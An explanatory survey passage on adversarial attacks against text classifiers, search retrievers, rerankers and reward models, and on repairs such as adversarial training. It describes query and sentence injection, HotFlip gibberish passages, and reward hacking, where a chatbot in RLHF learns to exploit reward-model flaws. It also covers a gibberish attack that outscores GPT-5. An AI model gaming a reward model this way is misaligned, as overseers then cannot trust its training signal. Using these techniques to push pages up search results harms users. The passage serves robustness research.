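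The gate and the interpreter need one round of training on simple made-up examples. Many of these contain invented words, as in "The food at the restaurant was wug", and the meaning of "wug" changes from one example to the next, so the model can only get the answer right by using the patch. After that, a developer can add or delete patches without retraining.

For the tests on real data, Murty and colleagues read 10 to 20 of the model's errors and wrote a few patches for each dataset. On Yelp reviews with slang such as "bomb" and "dope", the patches raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2%. The patched model also got every sentence right in a control test that used the same words in their usual sense. A search-and-replace rule that turned "bomb" into "good" scored 88.1% on that test.

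In another task, the model had to determine from a text whether two people were married. It confused having a child with someone and being someone's child. Seven patches raised its F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9 out of 100. Six of the seven lowered the score when used alone, because the gate often applied them where they didn't belong. When all seven were available, the system picked the one with the highest gate value, which was more often the right one.

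Fine-tuning took more than 100 labelled examples to match these seven patches, and more than 100 to match the patches for reviews that mention star ratings. For the slang, 16 examples were enough, but fine-tuning then made the model do worse on the control test because it had begun to learn that "bomb" is always good.

Written patches require more knowledge of the failure than the other repairs. Someone has to find the errors, work out what they have in common and describe it in a sentence. This suits a bug that a person can describe, like the one with "colour" and "color", but not a GCG suffix that works for no obvious reason. The system can also apply only one patch to each text, and every new patch adds to the running time.

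Murty and colleagues tested the patches on ordinary data and hand-built checks, but not against an attacker. Someone who knew the patches could try to write text that causes errors in the gate. Under one patch, for example, a review is negative if it gives one or two stars. The model correctly did not apply this patch to a remark about deducting one star from an otherwise excellent visit, but nobody searched for wording that would trigger the patch by mistake.

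## Search and reward models: does a repair cover other attacks?

Developers usually retest a repaired model with the attack it trained on and perhaps one or two others, so it is often unclear which other attacks the repair covers. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran a broader test in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They applied five repairs, and a combination of four of them, to models that score texts for search engines and chatbot training, then attacked each repaired model in up to five ways.

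### Models that score texts

A retriever finds passages that might answer a search query. It turns the query and each passage into vectors, then scores each passage by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's. The passage vectors don't depend on the query, so a search engine can compute them in advance and search millions of passages quickly. A reranker reads the query and one passage together, which takes much longer, so it only reorders the retriever's best results. A reward model scores a chatbot's response to a prompt. Chatbot training uses these scores in place of human ratings because people can't rate every response.

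The retriever in these experiments had 110 million parameters, the reranker 600 million and the main reward model 3 billion. All three learn from comparisons. For a reward model, each training example is a prompt with one response that people chose and one they rejected. If the model scores them s_c and s_r, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the first section. Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference of 1 gives a loss of 0.31. If an attacker's edits raise the rejected response to 2.0, the loss is 0.97 and the model now prefers the wrong response. The retriever and reranker learn in the same way from one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones.

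Failure is therefore easy to define: the model scores a worse text above a better one. This definition doesn't require deciding first what counts as harmful or unhelpful. It does assume that the worse text is still worse after the edits, just as a label-preserving edit must leave the correct label unchanged.

### The attacks

| Attack | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | Insert, delete or swap characters; repeat, delete or swap words | An irrelevant passage ranks first, or a rejected response outscores the chosen one |
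| HotFlip swaps | Replace tokens, using the gradient as a guide | The same |
| Masked-model swaps | Replace words or tokens with ones that a language model finds likely in that position | The same |
| Sentence injection | Add an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage or a chosen response | The score goes up |
| Query injection | Add the search query to an irrelevant passage | The passage ranks first |

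In one example, the query was "is caffeine an narcotic" and the irrelevant passage was about trees. After 40 HotFlip swaps, the retriever ranked the passage first, although its second half had become gibberish such as "members lifestyle heavily for suspected brasil prison". Query injection needed no search, and pasting the query into the middle of an advertisement for a spy thriller moved it to the top.

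The three attacks that swap or damage words use beam search. They keep the best 16 versions of a text, try 16 variations of each, and continue for up to 512 steps. Only HotFlip needs the model's gradients. The injection attacks add their text at the start, middle or end of the original, or use a language model to work it in.

The injection attacks come from *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025), which added passages made of a query followed by random words to a search collection. One retriever ranked such a passage first for 2.3% of queries, and for 43.5% when the passage contained the query three times. GPT-4o, working as a relevance judge, never gave these passages its top mark, but it gave that mark to 53.2% of relevant passages that began with a random sentence. The top mark may still be right in some of those cases, since the passage may still answer the query. A rise in the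 score when the sentence is added is clearer evidence of a failure, because an unrelated sentence shouldn't make a passage more relevant.

### A penalty for higher scores

Three of the repairs train the model on simple edits, HotFlip swaps or injections. For each training text x, the program makes an edited version x′ and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + w\cdot\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

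Here s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the training. If a passage scores 0.40 and its edited version 0.55, the penalty before weighting is 0.15², or 0.0225. If the edited version scores 0.35, the penalty is zero, so training still allows lower scores for damaged text. Adding a query to an irrelevant passage may reasonably raise its score a little, so for query injection the penalty applies only if the edited passage outscores the relevant one.

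The fourth repair, PGD (projected gradient descent), shifts the embeddings in a harmful direction, much as Miyato and colleagues did. In the fifth, a language model paraphrases each text, and training penalizes any difference between the scoring model's scores for the text and its paraphrase.

Tamber and colleagues trained each repair at three strengths. The combined version uses PGD together with simple edits, HotFlip swaps and injections, choosing one kind of edit at random for each text. It leaves out paraphrasing, which had helped little.

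### What carried over

They tested the reward models on 100 prompts, each with three rejected responses to attack. The table gives attack success rates as percentages at medium training strength, with the average number of search steps in brackets.

| Reward model's training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
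| Simple edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| PGD | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 |
| Injections | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 |
| Combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

HotFlip training cut HotFlip's success rate from 95.3% to 68.3% and raised the average number of steps from 94 to 258. The averages count a failed attack as 512 steps, so some of that rise comes from the extra failures. But the average for successful attacks also rose, from about 73 steps to about 140, so the model became harder to fool even where the attack still worked.

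The protection carried over well to simple edits but hardly at all to masked-model swaps, which still succeeded 97% of the time. That figure may overstate the weakness, because enough plausible swaps can turn a bad response into a better one. In one example, a model had complied with a request for a program that generates racial slurs. After 195 masked-model swaps, the response ended with a statement that racist content is illegal. The response was still bad because the earlier instructions remained, but a good reward model might reasonably give it a higher score than the original. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge this problem for single swaps but report no human check of the longer attacks.

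Training the scoring model on simple edits protected it against HotFlip more than training on random character edits protected the news classifier. The penalty may explain the difference, because it applies whenever a typo raises the score, even if the ranking stays the same.

The other two models show how much the results depend on what one is repairing.

| Model and training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection |
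|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 99.7 (63) | 100 (16) | 100 (34) | 31.2 | 4.31 |
| Retriever, HotFlip swaps | 99.7 (66) | 100 (18) | 100 (35) | 30.2 | 3.74 |
| Retriever, injections | 99.3 (64) | 100 (16) | 100 (34) | 10.2 | 1.70 |
| Retriever, combined | 93.5 (163) | 100 (24) | 100 (44) | 10.4 | 1.28 |
| Reranker, ordinary | 94.2 (122) | 97.9 (62) | 93.8 (88) | 21.1 | 3.08 |
| Reranker, HotFlip swaps | 85.2 (202) | 88.3 (178) | 91.4 (111) | 21.8 | 2.96 |
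| Reranker, injections | 96.2 (112) | 100 (52) | 95.9 (83) | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Reranker, combined | 80.8 (273) | 94.5 (151) | 92.4 (116) | 0.32 | 0.03 |

HotFlip training barely helped the retriever. HotFlip swaps fooled it every time both before and after training, and the average attack needed only two more steps afterward. Injection training nearly eliminated injection failures in the reranker but made it slightly more vulnerable to HotFlip, whose success rate rose from 97.9% to 100% while the average number of steps fell from 62 to 52. The change in success rate is small, but the number of steps fell at all three training strengths, so the drop is probably not a fluke of one training run.

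The retriever's 100% doesn't apply to retrievers in general. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) used HotFlip to write up to 50 gibberish passages and planted them among millions of real ones. The attack succeeded on a query if one of these passages reached the top 20 results. They wrote the passages using one set of queries and tested them on another, which is harder than attacking a single known query. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several facts to answer, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of queries against Contriever, an older retriever. It succeeded on 11.0% against the much newer Qwen3 retriever and on none against another retriever, GTE.

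Li and colleagues trace much of Contriever's weakness to its scoring. Contriever multiplies the matching numbers in the query and passage vectors and adds up the results, so a long passage vector can score highly even if it points in the wrong direction. With the query at (1, 0), a good passage at (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.9, and a planted one at (5, 8) scores 5. Cosine similarity ignores length and gives them 0.95 and 0.53. Many of the newer retrievers were also more robust to typos than the older ones, but replacing words in the query with synonyms remained a problem for all kinds of retriever.

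*RAGuard* (2026), another retriever repair, is meant for systems that look up documents before answering. It trains the retriever on artificially poisoned passages. The paper cautions that the retriever may have partly memorised which documents suit the training queries, and it does not claim that the repair works outside the tested data.

### Can one model resist everything?

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that resisting one attack can require being vulnerable to another. Their proof uses an artificial task in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and usually matches the correct answer, while each weak feature is only slightly correlated with it.

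Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 in the direction of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sum is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by only 0.04 moves the sum's average to −200, making the classifier wrong about 98% of the time. Shifts this small don't change the answer of a classifier that uses only the strong feature, but an attacker can reverse that answer by changing the strong feature by 2, which would hardly affect the sum.

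For this task, no classifier can do better on average against the two attacks than one that gives every input the same answer. Real data doesn't necessarily behave like this, but Tramèr and Boneh found a milder form of the same conflict when they trained image classifiers on several attacks at once. The error rate under each attack was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for a classifier trained on that attack alone. The strength of an attack can matter in the same way as its type. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) compared image classifiers trained on attacks of different strengths, and the classifier trained at a given strength was nearly always the best at that strength.

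Combined training worked better on text scorers. HotFlip succeeded 64.7% of the time against the reward model with combined training, slightly less than the 68.3% against the one trained only on HotFlip swaps. Combined training also protected the retriever against sentence injection nearly as well as injection training did. The main exception was the reranker, where HotFlip succeeded 94.5% of the time after combined training, compared with 88.3% after HotFlip training.

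However, the combined models had trained on some form of every attack in the test except masked-model swaps, so only those swaps test whether the repair transfers to an unfamiliar attack. Against them, the combined reward model's failure rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, although the attacker needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues also left some known attacks out of the test, such as swaps chosen from a table of synonyms.

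### How a small attack budget misleads

Suppose an attack needs 40, 60, 80 and 100 edits to fool a model on four texts, and a repair triples each of these numbers. If an evaluator allows up to 100 edits per text, the attack success rate falls from 100% to zero, but with a limit of 300 it stays at 100%. Neither success rate shows that the attack now needs three times as many edits.

Tamber and colleagues demonstrate this with a retriever that they trained on simple edits at high strength. They attacked it with two search budgets.

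| | 8 versions, 8 variations, up to 128 steps | 16 versions, 16 variations, up to 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retriever | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Repaired retriever | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The repair seems to prevent 87% of successful attacks with the small search budget, but 22% with the large one. The large search can score 131,072 candidates per text, 16 times as many as the small one. Scoring that many for every test passage is a lot for a researcher, but someone promoting a single web page might well consider it worthwhile.

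Success rates measured with a very large search budget can also understate progress. Under the larger search, the repaired retriever still failed 78% of the time, but the average attack took 263 steps, up from 63. Evaluations should therefore report steps alongside success rates. If attackers pay for each attempt, or if a search engine blocks anyone who submits thousands of variations of the same page, a fourfold increase in steps may be enough to stop them.

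More model calls help an attack only if its search can use them. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) tested several attacks on text classifiers with larger budgets of model calls. TextFooler's success rate levelled off early, while GeneticAttack kept fooling the models on more texts, especially long film reviews. More calls are of little use to TextFooler once its greedy search has gone through the words. A plateau may therefore mean that the search is stuck, even if the model has plenty of weaknesses left. Howe and colleagues found no such plateau, even in adversarially trained classifiers.

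The attack budget can also be the number of planted passages. When Li and colleagues planted 50 passages instead of 10, the success rate against one of the newer retrievers rose from 15.6% to 43.8%. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting failed attacks together with the search that produced them, and not treating them as proof of robustness. Testing therefore takes a lot of computing time. For a single reward model, the HotFlip test alone took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics card, compared with about 36 card-hours to train the combined version.

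### Performance on ordinary texts

The repairs mostly preserved performance on unedited texts, and often improved it. Tamber and colleagues tested the retriever and the reranker on 12 search datasets, scoring from 0 to 100 how well the top ten results put the most relevant passages first. Combined training raised the average score from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. The reward model's average accuracy at picking the preferred response fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, but a larger version with 8 billion parameters improved from 66.9% to 67.8%.

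PGD at medium strength gave the retriever its best average, 58.1. This fits earlier results from Miyato and colleagues and from FreeLB, where shifting embeddings improved ordinary accuracy more than robustness.

However, the average can rise even when the score on one dataset falls sharply. With PGD at high strength, the retriever's average was 57.3, still slightly above the ordinary model's, but its score on Natural Questions, a set of real questions that people typed into Google, fell from 51.6 to 42.5. Gains on other datasets, such as one of claims about climate change, offset that drop. A developer whose users mostly ask questions like those in Natural Questions would have made the search engine noticeably worse.

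### When the chatbot is the attacker

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad response, the chatbot can learn to produce it, which is called reward hacking. This resembles an adversarial attack, except that nobody intends any harm, and the search for high-scoring responses can run for thousands of steps.

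Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its labels, then trained chatbots to score highly on those models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result as a gold score that first rises and then falls as the chatbot moves away from its starting point.

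The usual precaution is to charge the chatbot for moving away. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where R is the reward for response y to prompt x. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities π have drifted from the original ones, π₀. If the original model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The number β sets the price of this drift.

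The penalty slows reward hacking but does not correct the reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to correct it in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a chatbot to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. Such a large disagreement usually meant that the response was bad. The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

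They then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with a normal response as the better one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The process took three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF. It also can't find mistakes that both reward models share. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the chatbots worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

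Tamber and colleagues also tested their combined repair by training copies of Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary and repaired reward models and comparing the copies' answers to 1,774 prompts. They used an AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to judge which answer in each pair was better, showing it each pair in both orders.

| Reward model's repair | Price of drift (β) | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
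| High strength | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High strength | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |
| Medium strength | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium strength | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

A win means the chatbot trained with the repaired reward model beat one trained with the ordinary reward model at the same β. The advantage is small but statistically significant in all four comparisons. Chatbots trained with repaired reward models also tended to drift less from the original Llama, and least with the high-strength repair.

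These chatbots drifted less and still gave slightly better answers, which is evidence against the explanation that they drifted less because they had learned less. Ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted this result. The high-strength reward model and the unrepaired one both scored 70.3% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models recognise the better response.

The AI judge is the weakest part of the evidence because it may miss some flaws. Bukharin and colleagues had people and two AI judges check their attacks on one reward model. An attack worked if the reward model gave the worse response a higher score. People confirmed that 83% of the attacks had worked, while DeepSeek R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. If Gemini, the judge in the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, misses the same flaws as the reward models, a chatbot could win by exploiting them. The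 comparison had no human judges to rule this out.

It also did not include the strongest known attack on reward models, which came out two months later. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. They had a language model write responses, replaced each token with another according to a fixed random list, and trained the language model to make the resulting gibberish score highly. The attack needed only the reward model's scores.

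At the start of training, the gibberish scored −18.15 on average, and about 1% of it outscored answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 to the same prompts. By the end it averaged 43.78, against 17.48 for GPT-5, and all 800 test responses outscored GPT-5's. Random tokens averaged −3.42, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to just any gibberish, and it takes a search to find the gibberish that scores well.

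The attack's success also depended on response length. In a variant that used a different token list, responses averaged about 7 when cut off at 1,792 tokens and over 30 at the full 2,048, so a test with a slightly lower length limit would have missed the weakness. Zhang and colleagues switched off the penalty for drift. A chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF, which includes that penalty, would be much less likely to write such text. They suggest adversarial training on the gibberish as a repair but haven't tried it.
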